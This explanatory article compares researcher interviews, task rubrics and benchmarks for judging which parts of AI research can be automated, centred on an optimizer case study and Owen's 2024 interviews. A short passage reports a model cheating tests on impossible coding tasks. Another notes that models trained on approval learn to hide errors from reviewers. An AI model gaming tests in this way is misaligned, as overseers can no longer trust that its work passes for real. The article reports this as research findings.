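# Which parts of AI research can be automated: researcher interviews, task lists and benchmarks compared

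## What AI research work consists of and what it means to rate it

AI research work is everything people do to develop better AI models, from choosing an idea to running the training that tests it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts both work on safety and security and work that makes models more capable. AI systems already do some of this work. If they came to do most of it, each generation of models could help build the next, and progress might become much faster. To find out how close that is, researchers have mostly split the work into tasks (separable pieces such as fixing a bug or choosing the next experiment) and judged how far AI can take over each one.

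Three properties recur in those judgments. Checkability is how easily and reliably one can tell whether a result is right, ideally with a program rather than a person. Compute requirement is the chip time needed to do a task or test its result. Research judgment, which the sources often call "research taste," is the skill of choosing questions and experiments, and of interpreting results when no score is decisive. The importance of each property varies from step to step, even within a single project.

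### One project, from idea to adoption

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and a rule called the optimizer changes the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the error, or loss. Training starts with pretraining on enormous amounts of general text. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks in post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements. But most of the money has gone into pretraining. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 95 percent of the cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, so an optimizer that reaches the same loss with less pretraining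 can save a lot of money.

AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, has long been the usual optimizer. Suppose a team wants to try Muon, which treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. Muon takes a running average of recent gradients (the directions in which the loss falls), writes it as M = UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with something close to UVᵀ. This keeps the directions of the update and evens out their sizes. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon*, the original release, that it improved sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data) by more than 30 percent.

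Ideas of this kind are easy to produce, and AI can produce them too. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes a case in which an agent (an AI model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor) received an open-ended question about optimizers, a codebase and several graphics chips (GPUs). Its optimizer variants beat both AdamW and Muon throughout the training of a model with 124 million parameters. Establishing whether the variants were new would have taken a deeper search of earlier work. A company also can't tell from a lead at that model size whether an idea is worth months of work, so picking the one to pursue takes research judgment.

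In planning an experiment, the team has to decide which model sizes to train, on how much data, and against what baseline. The choice of baseline has misled many people. Wen and colleagues found that a widely copied AdamW recipe was so poorly tuned that changing only the learning rate could make a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed that other optimizers were up to 2× faster than baselines like this one, but when Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer with equal care, no speedup exceeded 1.4×. A program could have confirmed the earlier papers' arithmetic without detecting that their baselines were poorly tuned.

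The next step is experiment implementation, which means turning a described experiment into working code and running it. Checkability helps most here, because the program either runs or crashes. Some of the code may consist of kernels, low-level programs that make the chip carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as possible. Kernels suit automatic checking because a test can compare a kernel's output with that of a slow, trusted version and time them both. However, a researcher quoted in Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described code that gives mathematically wrong results without throwing an error, and called it very hard to debug. Such a bug could wrongly make Muon look like a bad optimizer.

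A team can hand over much of the work on small training runs. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 experiments, each with at most ten minutes of training on one GPU, and a program that scored every attempt. The best run cut the number of optimizer updates needed to reach a target quality from 761 to 267, although the target was slightly looser than what the starting program had achieved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from a well-tuned Muon optimizer, which left less room for improvement. In 48 hours, its system cut the steps needed to reach a target loss from 3,325 to 3,237.5, measured on fresh random seeds.

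Even a clean score can mislead. In another task from the same study, the coding agent Claude Code had to improve a program that steers a second AI agent. Its changes raised the score by 16.7 points on test questions it could practice on, but by only 1.9 on questions the researchers had held back. Results can also depend on what is measured. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but that AdamW won on language models when the measure was training time, because the Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite work that gets the overhead of such optimizers below 10 percent per step, so Muon may have lost here because of how it was coded. Someone still has to notice that and decide whether to compare the optimizers on equal data or equal training time.

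A team cannot afford to repeat every test at full size, so it extrapolates with scaling laws, curves that relate loss to model size or amount of data. For a model of fixed size, Wen and colleagues fitted AdamW's loss as

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. To get a speedup, they took the loss that a rival optimizer had reached, solved the equation for the amount of data AdamW would need to match it, and divided that by the amount the rival had used. If Muon gets to some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. On this measure the advantage of the best optimizers shrank from about 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. A further extrapolation had Muon doing slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. The runs also had to go all the way to the end, because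 the loss curves of two optimizers can cross late in training.

Compute becomes the main cost in the large run, which needs a cluster of many GPUs working on one model, so nobody gets to repeat it a hundred times. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the chip company NVIDIA, reports runs of up to about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. That is around 500,000 times as many as the starting program in Auto-Research Arena, which uses roughly 10¹⁷ (its tokens multiplied by its operations per token).

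Some faults only show up in larger models. Khona and colleagues also tested SOAP, a relative of Muon that rescales its updates using statistics from past gradients. To save time, the standard code refreshes part of this calculation only about every ten training steps, and it leaves the current gradient out of the refresh. Training became unstable but recovered at 621 million parameters, then diverged at 8 billion. Refreshing at every step did not fix the problem until the calculation also included the current gradient. A team that tested only the small model could easily have dismissed the instability as harmless.

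Training on a cluster creates its own engineering problems. Engineers usually divide an optimizer's work by splitting each matrix across GPUs. This works for AdamW, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so Khona and colleagues rewrote the system to give each GPU complete matrices. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that at a trillion parameters, some of the values a model uses to relate words to one another can grow without limit, and that the fix has been added to NVIDIA's low-level chip libraries. Much of this work can be checked in principle, but checking it requires the cluster.

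When a training run succeeds, researchers still have to interpret the results, which are usually mixed. In the largest comparison by Khona and colleagues, a model with 72 billion parameters averaged 63.5 on coding tests when trained with the Muon optimizer and 59.0 with AdamW, but on mathematics it averaged 80.8 with Muon and 84.0 with AdamW. The Muon run also used batches twice as large, so the optimizer was not the only difference. Whether Muon did better overall depends on what the model is for and on whether the mathematics result would hold up in a second run.

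The last step is deciding whether to adopt the new optimizer, which depends on all the earlier steps and on some things the team hasn't tested. The evidence is also still changing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon keeps a speedup of 20 to 30 percent at 1.2 billion parameters, and that it beat AdamW at 8 billion with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Those conditions are close to the ones in which the earlier extrapolation predicted that plain Muon would fall behind. Results after post-training are uncertain too. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found Muon level with AdamW or slightly ahead when models learn from worked examples, while *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that the comparison reverses depending on the amount of pretraining data. Some teams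 have adopted Muon anyway. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes using it throughout training. A team could confirm its choice only with a second full-size run using the old optimizer, at about the price of the first, so it has to rely on research judgment instead.

### Why studies rate tasks and not jobs

One person with the job title "AI researcher" might do all of this. A single rating for that job would average the ten-minute runs with the decision to adopt, and would describe neither accurately. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) draws on labor economics to argue that technology takes over tasks, so an occupation can change greatly in some tasks while others stay the same. Owen's interviews with eight researchers also produced a description of their workflow as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, much like the project above.

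Research work can be divided into broader or narrower tasks. O*NET, the standard database of American occupations, covers about 1,000 jobs, and one of its tasks for computer researchers is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software." That could describe almost anything in the Muon project. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list, with the rule that a task should be split if AI would plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times. Epoch AI considered sorting the list by pretraining and post-training but decided against it, partly because tasks like writing experiment code would appear under both.

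A task can also be automated fully, with AI doing it from start to finish in place of a person, or partially, with a person still doing it but faster. An agent that tunes the learning rate overnight and returns the best setting has fully automated that task. One that plots the loss curves and points out an odd spike has partially automated the reading of results. Owen also lists deskilling as an effect, where the task remains but takes less skill. Whether automation is full or partial can depend on how the task is defined, because an agent that writes all the code may leave a person with the new task of checking it. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift toward such checking.

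### Three questions behind "automatable"

When someone calls a task automatable, they may mean that AI can do it, that people use AI for it, or that automating it would speed up progress. One of these can easily be true without the others.

An agent may tune Muon's learning rate well in a test and still go unused because the company's code is awkward to connect to or its GPUs are busy with other work. Chan and colleagues therefore treat test scores as early signs of what AI could take over, and propose separate measures of what it has taken over, such as how researchers spend their time. Use doesn't prove ability either, since a team might let AI draft every experiment and then rewrite most of the drafts.

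Speed is harder still to infer. Owen warns that automating tasks may not speed up projects, since computing may become the bottleneck. Suppose the Muon project takes ten weeks, four spent on coding and six on waiting for training runs. An AI that did all the coding instantly would still leave the six weeks of waiting. Hours can also understate a task's importance. The interviewed researchers say that choosing the idea takes little time, but a bad choice wastes all ten weeks, so an AI that chose better might speed up progress while saving hardly any labor.

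Some studies of these questions score tasks by their features, using rubrics from labor economics. Others interview researchers or have experts rate long lists of tasks. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test what agents can do, and newer tests are meant to measure open-ended research and research judgment. AI companies also report on how their own staff use AI and what they think they gain from it.

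## Scoring a task by its features

One way to predict which tasks AI will take over is to rate the tasks themselves, without running any AI. If machines do best where the goal is clear and feedback comes quickly, tasks with those features should be automated first. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) applied this approach to the American economy in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* They scored the tasks in O*NET using a rubric for "suitability for machine learning", which covered features such as well-defined inputs and outputs and clear feedback. They found some suitable tasks in most occupations, but few occupations that machines could take over entirely.

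Ratings of this kind have a weak record. Owen reports that they explained perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation. That estimate also covers a method that matches task descriptions to patents, and it gives no separate figure for the 2018 rubric. Hiring and wages depend on much besides technology, so a rubric that predicts them badly could still be right about what machines can do. Owen adds that such methods can't predict when AI could do half the hours of work that researchers put into a leading language model.

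The 2018 rubric also predates today's language models. Several 2026 frameworks start from those models and give much more weight to whether anyone can check the result.

### Eight features of a learnable task

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each of 17,951 O*NET tasks. The paper starts from the way developers now improve their models, which is to have a model attempt a task many times and strengthen whatever earned a high score. An environment is the software in which the model acts, together with some way of scoring what it did. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, rates the tasks. Those that need a human body, 43.9 percent of the total, automatically get zero. The others get a whole number from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions.

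| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program settles it |
| Simulation | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and trivially cheap to copy |
| Observability | Critical information is tacit | All the information is in digital form |
| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure |
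| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that hang on one another | A single step |
| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate and specific at every step |
| Tool access | Complex graphical programs with no scripting | Plain text, code or a command line |
| Output | Nothing tangible to grade | A self-contained product |

If S is the average of the eight scores, the index for the task is

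(S − 1) / 9 × 100,

so all ones give 0 and all tens give 100.

Averaging the dimensions is questionable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task with perfect verification and no simulation is no easier to train on than one with perfect simulation and no verification. But if lacking either is enough to prevent training, the scores should be multiplied, or the lowest one should be used as the task's score. An average lets the other seven dimensions make up for the missing one, so a task with 1 for verification and 10 for everything else still gets 87.5. This hardly matters in most of the economy, because the dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Tool access is the exception, since it is almost unrelated to verification. Nearly all AI research happens in code and text, so it would score high on tool access whether or not anyone could check the results.

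The ratings are stable across language models. When two other models scored the same tasks, the correlations between models ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The ratings could still be inaccurate, since all three models could make the same errors.

A more informative comparison is with Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Across occupations, the new index correlates at 0.91 with their most widely cited measure. Once both exclude physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38, and with the human-rated version it is slightly negative. Much of the agreement had come from physical jobs like dishwashing. Among digital tasks, the occupations that score high on the older measure and low on the new one are mostly in research, engineering and writing, where a model saves time but the output is hard to verify or simulate. AI research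 is this kind of work. The older measure comes closer to measuring partial automation and the new one full automation, so both could be right. Neither comparison tests the index against what employers have automated, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink name as a next step.

### Novelty and the work left to people

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human effort remains when a person works with an agent. The task is a row of E small decisions. Some fraction of them is novel, in the sense that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and divides the work into pieces. Writing n for the novel fraction, human effort is

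H = (n + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the other three terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Everything in the bracket multiplies E, so a task twice as long takes twice the human effort. Better agents shrink the bracket but leave that proportion alone. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing: if a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

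Liang then adds verifiability, v, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a program can check the output. The version with numbers is

H / E = n(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02.

The 0.8 is the rate at which an agent corrects itself when it has an automatic check, 0.05 is the cost of human checking, and 0.02 is a fixed cost of coordination. One unit of effort is what it takes to specify one decision. For a task of 1,000 decisions, some illustrative values of n and v give these amounts of human effort:

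| | Easy to check (v = 0.9) | Hard to check (v = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly routine (n = 0.1) | 53, e.g. fixing ordinary bugs | 157, e.g. a standard report |
| Mostly novel (n = 0.8) | 249, e.g. a new algorithm with a test suite | 801, e.g. frontier research |

The best and worst corners are unsurprising, but the order of the other two depends on constants that Liang chose rather than measured. If human checking took 0.5 units per decision instead of 0.05, the standard report would take 562 units and the new algorithm 294, so the routine task would need more human effort than the novel one.

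A further problem is that the first term lets a good automatic check reduce the effort novelty requires. But Liang also argues that knowing whether an output is correct doesn't help anyone know what the correct output is, so a check shouldn't reduce the effort of specifying novel decisions. Without that reduction, the new algorithm would take 825 units, more than three times as many as the formula gives.

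The experiments on optimizers support the lower figure, at least for work with a clear target. The agents in Auto-Research Arena improved a training program with little more than a score to guide them, and nobody specified each change. Liang accepts that even a long task can require little human effort, provided that the objective is complete and a machine can check it, and gives the search for good training settings as one example. How much of AI research has such an objective is still disputed. Liang considers tuning, scaling experiments and code optimization routine enough to automate, but new architectures and new ways of training almost entirely novel.

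### The price of a check

In Liang's model, a person has to stay involved in a task that nobody can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that companies may instead skip the check.

Their model has two cost conditions. Doing the task with AI has to cost less than a person's wage, and checking the result has to fit within a budget, which is the most anyone would pay for safety or what the task is worth. They write the cost of checking as

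w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the checker's experience. The whole wait counts, even if the checker spends most of it on other things, because an error can do damage until someone finds it. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experts also charge more. One who is twice as experienced and earns twice as much costs exactly the same.

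When a task is cheap to automate and the budget covers checking the results, agents can do the work and people can vouch for it. If automation is cheap but checking costs more than the budget allows, the task falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone," where a company gains by using work it has not verified. Tasks that are expensive to automate stay with people, whether or not the results are easy to check.

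This usefully corrects rubrics that treat poor checkability as protection against automation. Poor checkability may do less to protect the quality of the work than to protect the job. But the model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate either cost for any particular research task. The boundary also moves, because a task that failed the second condition last year may pass it now if someone has written a test that lets a machine do the checking in place of an expert.

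### Results that no score settles

Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend), made a simpler distinction in *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks* (2024). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a spectrum. At the crisp end, success can be verified and experts reliably agree, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. At the fuzzy end, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree, as when deciding what a research paper implies.

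A fuzzy task can be easy for AI. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can say precisely what makes the answer right, but people have no trouble judging it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore separate such tasks from those where human judgment is systematically flawed, and they put steering a body of research in the second group. Training on human approval works badly for that group because the model learns to produce what reviewers accept, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones reviewers miss.

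Leike has since written in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck. But the same essay reports that Anthropic's Claude now does most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models have said and done. That work is also fairly fuzzy, so fuzziness alone is a poor guide to what AI will take over.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the question that an evaluator has to answer. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds:

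- "Number-go-up" work, where the question is whether a metric improved.
- Normal science, where evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct.
- Conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs can't carry the evaluation and people have to rely on thinking it through.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the first kind of research and least optimistic about the last, because people have a poor record of reaching agreement by thought alone. Research that makes models more capable includes a lot of the first kind and some of the second, so by this standard it should be easier to automate than much of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues agree, since capability is generally easier to measure.

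Results can be hard to check for unrelated reasons, which a single scale from easy to hard would obscure, though it would be simpler. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tasks that are merely expensive to verify from the others, and predicts that AI will take over the expensive ones much sooner. This distinction matters a great deal in AI research, where some results have good measurements that cost millions of dollars.

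### Three research tasks scored

Three tasks illustrate how the frameworks work in practice: speeding up a kernel, choosing the data mixture for a large training run, and choosing a research direction for a team. The data mixture is how much of the training text is code, mathematics, web pages and so on. All the scores are the author's illustrations and don't come from any study. The checking costs assume a wage of $150 an hour and a checker with an experience of 1.

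| | Speeding up a kernel | Choosing the data mixture | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Simulation | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Observability | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Variability | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision depth | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Feedback | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool access | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Output | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| **Index, 0 to 100** | **82** | **57** | **25** |
| Novelty n, verifiability v | 0.2, 0.95 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
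| **Human effort per 100 decisions** | **7** | **29** | **89** |
| Time until the result is known | 6 minutes | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| **Cost of one check (w × t / S)** | **$15** | **$151,000** | **$1.3 million** |
| Crisp or fuzzy | Crisp | Crisp measurements, fuzzy choice of what to measure | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |
| Question for the evaluator | Did the number improve? | Did it improve, and will that hold at full size? | Is this worth a year? |

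Every method ranks the tasks in the same order, but this agreement supports the ranking less than it seems to, because they all in some way score a task higher when its results are easier to check. The kernel is the easy case because a program can test every new version. Using AI and checking its work both cost little here, so both cost conditions hold.

Choosing a research direction scores badly throughout, and nearly half of its 25 points come from tool access alone, because an agent can write a proposal as plain text. Averaging is misleading here too, since an agent that can write a plan may not be able to pick a good one. The task's place in the cost model is also uncertain. If a competent choice still costs more from an AI than from a person, people will keep the task. If AI proposals become cheap and persuasive, a company might follow them for a year before learning whether they were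 any good. The task doesn't fit neatly into Carlsmith's categories either, because experiments will eventually give evidence about the direction, but people mostly have to think it through when they choose.

The frameworks have difficulty scoring the choice of data mixture because testing a mixture can take so much computing. Once training ends, a program can measure the model's loss and test scores, but training takes weeks on a cluster. A team can try mixtures on small models first, but it then has to judge whether the best one will still be best at full size. The advantage of new optimizers shrinks in larger models, which suggests that small-scale results for mixtures may not hold either.

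None of the eight dimensions measures compute cost. Simulation comes closest, but its top score describes something both digital and trivially cheap, and a large training run is digital but not cheap. The mixture's score of 3 is a compromise. Raising it to 9, the kernel's score, would raise the mixture's index from 57 to 65, so the difference between minutes on one GPU and weeks on thousands changes the index by eight points through this dimension.

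Liang's formula has no term for computing. It counts human thought and excludes waiting, so a check that costs $20 million raises v as much as a free one. Catalini and colleagues include computing in the cost of doing a task, where a larger supply of it makes automation cheaper, but they leave it out of the cost of checking. If the six-week run uses 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, the computing costs about $20 million, over 130 times the $151,000 in the table. A fair comparison with a second mixture would cost that much again. The distinctions Leike and Carlsmith draw concern how people judge a result and don't cover its price.

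If a task needs a lot of compute, that is better evidence that it will remain slow than that people will keep doing it. A developer can't put an agent through thousands of full-size runs, so reinforcement learning on the real task is impractical. But human researchers can't practice on thousands of them either. Both have to learn from small runs and a few large ones. An agent that does this slightly better could take over the decisions, though compute would still limit the pace of progress.

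### What only observation can settle

Some inputs to these scores are not really features of the task. Novelty is the clearest case, because Liang defines it by what a particular agent can predict. A kernel for an unfamiliar chip may be novel to one agent and routine to its successor, even though the work is the same. Liang uses novelty to explain a trial in which Becker and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower on their own projects. The explanation is plausible, but Liang offers no separate measurement of how novel the tasks were, so the argument relies on the slowdown itself as evidence of novelty. An agent that learned during a task would be a bigger problem, because the novel fraction would fall as it worked. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

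Verification scores have a similar weakness. Scoring the kernel task 9 assumes that writing a fast and correct kernel is the easiest way to pass the test. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. How often this happens on possible tasks, and how often a reviewer notices, depends on the model and the test, so a rater who has only a description of the task can't know either rate.

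A rater also can't see how much judgment a crisp-looking task requires. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent probes another model for bad behavior. The agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens, and those choices affect what anyone can conclude from the experiment. Benchmarks reveal some of this judgment, but the LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* argues that they contain too few fuzzy tasks. People who do the work have to supply the rest, either by rating tasks they know, as in Epoch AI's list, or by describing where their time goes and what tends to go wrong.

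## Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with eight researchers

David Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, asked eight researchers and engineers to describe their work and predict which parts of it AI would take over. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, funded the interviews, and Epoch AI published the results in August 2024. Earlier surveys had collected predictions from far more people about when this would happen. In one that Owen cites, over half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 50% chance that AI could do every task of an AI researcher by 2044. But answers ranged from years to centuries, and the results changed with the wording of the question. Owen wanted to know why researchers disagreed so much and which tasks they had in mind.

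### Who took part and what Owen asked

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. They also needed a background in designing new architectures or algorithms, improving models after pretraining, or building large models. Owen found candidates through recent publications, professional connections and referrals.

Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. Three of them worked mainly on training and one on evaluation. The other four did research on post-training, architectures and algorithms, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Of the eight, three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked in open-source projects, and one worked at a start-up. The remaining two were graduate students. Most did research themselves,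 though two described their jobs as mainly management.

That is a good spread for such a small group, but the interviews are better evidence of which views researchers hold, and why, than of how common each view is. Even if Owen had picked eight researchers at random, a view shared by five of them could be held by anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent of the field. People recruited through connections and referrals may also think more alike than a random eight would.

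Each interview lasted an hour and had two parts. In the first, participants described a typical day and then said which of their tasks AI might or might not automate in the next five years. In the second, which took up at least half of some interviews, they discussed two sample engineering tasks from tests of AI agents that were then in development. Because the predictions came first, the sample tasks are unlikely to explain why everyone's predictions centered on engineering.

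Owen then used thematic analysis, labeling the recurring ideas in the answers, going back over the answers with those labels, and counting how many researchers expressed each idea. Owen doesn't report having a second person label the answers independently, so the groupings depend on one person's reading of often hedged remarks.

### Eight tasks in a loop

The participants described their work as a cycle of designing experiments, running them and learning from the results, much like the one in *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for research agents. Owen divided this cycle into eight tasks and labeled each one easier to automate, harder to automate or unclear.

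| Task | Examples | Label | Owen's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and novel ideas; takes little time but is crucial |
| Detailed planning | Planning experiments, setting priorities | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version of an experiment | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving; takes a lot of time |
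| Performance engineering | Making existing code faster, improving a dataset | Unclear | Mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Reproducing errors, finding causes, fixing code | Easier | Even simple fixes are valuable; results are easier to verify |
| Organizing distributed training | Allocating chips, submitting jobs, tracing network faults | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details; the work differs a lot by role |
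| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, catching cluster problems | Easier | Repetitive and time-consuming, though it may need high reliability |
| Analyzing results | Judging whether results support a hypothesis | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

The interview guide contains no rating scale, so these labels are Owen's summary of the conversations rather than averaged scores. The reasons also combine how easily AI could do a task with how much it would help if it did, and the reasons for all three "easier" tasks include the expected benefit. Monitoring is the most doubtful of the three, because an assistant that overlooks one failed run at night can waste hours of a whole cluster's time, and Owen notes elsewhere that it's unclear whether automating only part of the job would help.

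Being able to check an agent's work matters most in debugging. After an agent proposes a fix, the researcher can run the program again and see whether the error is gone. An agent that succeeds only half the time can still be useful, because the researcher finds its failures quickly and they do little harm. When an agent analyzes results, however, no test reliably exposes a wrong interpretation, and the next experiments may build on it.

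Performance engineering can be hard, even though the same logic would count it as easier. A program can time the new code, and the feature-based rubrics would score that kind of work highly. But to write faster code for AI chips, one participant, P1 (Owen calls the eight P1 to P8), sometimes had to work out how the hardware was designed, because this kind of knowledge is rarely written down. A timer gives little help with finding the idea that makes code faster. The category is also broad enough to include improving a dataset, and a team may have to train a model to find out whether a change to the data helped.

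Detailed planning got its "unclear" label for a different reason. Senior researchers already hand some of this work to junior ones, as when a student carries out an advisor's idea. That suggests people can separate the planning from choosing a research direction, and perhaps give it to an agent. But participants disagreed about how much of it follows a formula.

The evidence on running experiments is the thinnest. Only two of the eight participants described organizing and monitoring runs as distinct work, so the labels for the tasks closest to large-scale computing rest largely on their accounts. P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs and studied the documentation of the software that schedules them. P5 spent much time on cluster problems that a typical research paper would never mention. Participants who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned this kind of work.

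The tasks also overlap more than they appear to in a table. Fixing a bug in a prototype means guessing at a cause, testing the guess and interpreting the result, which are the same steps that make up the research cycle. A hard bug can therefore require the same reasoning that makes analyzing results hard. Six participants stressed how much bugs differ in difficulty, so the label for debugging describes the simpler ones best.

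Two other activities have no label. Six participants talked about communicating with colleagues, mostly informally, and seven about studying other people's work. An agent that writes code wouldn't save time on either.

Chan and colleagues later used roughly the same division in their own account of AI research. Epoch AI has since built on it with a much finer list, and Owen was among those who gave feedback.

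### What stood in the way

Participants named five limitations of AI that would make their work hard to automate. Owen also recorded how many participants expected each limitation to ease substantially within five years.

| Obstacle | Raised by | Of these, expected major improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
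| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

These were largely points that people brought up themselves, so a count of two doesn't mean that the other six disagreed.

Everyone who raised reliability argued that if an AI makes mistakes, a person has to inspect its work, and slow inspection can cancel out the time saved. P5 gave the example of an agent that has to implement a method from a paper and reports that it failed. The method may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake, and a researcher who can't tell which may abandon a good idea. P2 added that a human engineer can usually explain what their code was meant to do, while an AI's explanations are weaker and less connected to the original intention. An unreliable agent therefore does much less harm where its work is easy to check.

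Open-ended planning covered goals that come without a method. P6 imagined telling an agent that a model scores 75 percent on some test and asking it to figure out how to get the model to 80. P6 expected tasks like this to be harder to automate than well-defined ones, even though the score is easy to check.

On long context, P2 argued that a model might accept an entire codebase as input without being able to use most of it. P1's example of deep reasoning was designing a way to write chip code that suits both the hardware and most of what deep learning researchers want to do, which takes many connected decisions. P6's example of novelty was training methods that only work at very large scale. An agent can't discover these by practicing on small models, and it has little to learn from because few people have ever done this. The cost of compute is part of why the task is hard to learn, for people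 as well as for AI.

Owen points out that deep reasoning and novelty resemble the obstacles in the 2018 rubric by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, although the participants arrived at them by talking about their own jobs. This resemblance gives the feature-based approach some support, but it doesn't show that the features predict automation, since researchers and economists may share intuitions about machines.

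Three participants raised compute as a separate, practical obstacle. Even a capable agent uses compute, especially if it runs its own experiments, and a company might prefer to use its chips for other experiments or larger models. The participants thought engineers could probably solve other practical problems, such as connecting agents to a company's code, but they were less confident that agents would use compute efficiently. An agent's research judgment affects how much compute it uses. If it runs fifty variants where an experienced researcher would have picked five, it may save labor, but it uses ten times the chip time.

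### Forecasts for the next five years

Owen sorted the forecasts, which run to about 2029, into three groups:

- Two participants were pessimistic. They expected AI assistance to help with easier software work but to do little for research.
- Four were somewhat optimistic. They expected assistants to keep improving and to be useful, while few tasks would become fully automated.
- Two were extremely optimistic. They expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description in plain language, which by their own accounts of their time could automate half or more of their work.

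Most participants stressed that they had low confidence in these predictions, but all eight expected automation to come mainly through engineering. None expected it to come through choosing hypotheses or interpreting results.

Owen concludes that researchers disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do the engineering, and less about which tasks matter. This describes six of the eight better than the two pessimists, who also doubted that an agent able to solve the sample tasks would speed up research much. Owen acknowledges that these two could share the others' expectations about what AI will be able to do. Better benchmark scores could settle the disagreement about timing, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the benchmark covers the wrong part of the job.

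The forecasts also reflect the models of 2024. P1 found GPT-4's reasoning too shallow, and P2 had doubts about the long inputs that companies were then starting to advertise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. That is already more automation of coding than most of the eight seem to have expected by 2029, although GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks. The description of the workflow has dated less than the list of obstacles, because it depends on how researchers work and not on what one generation of models could do.

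### Two sample tasks

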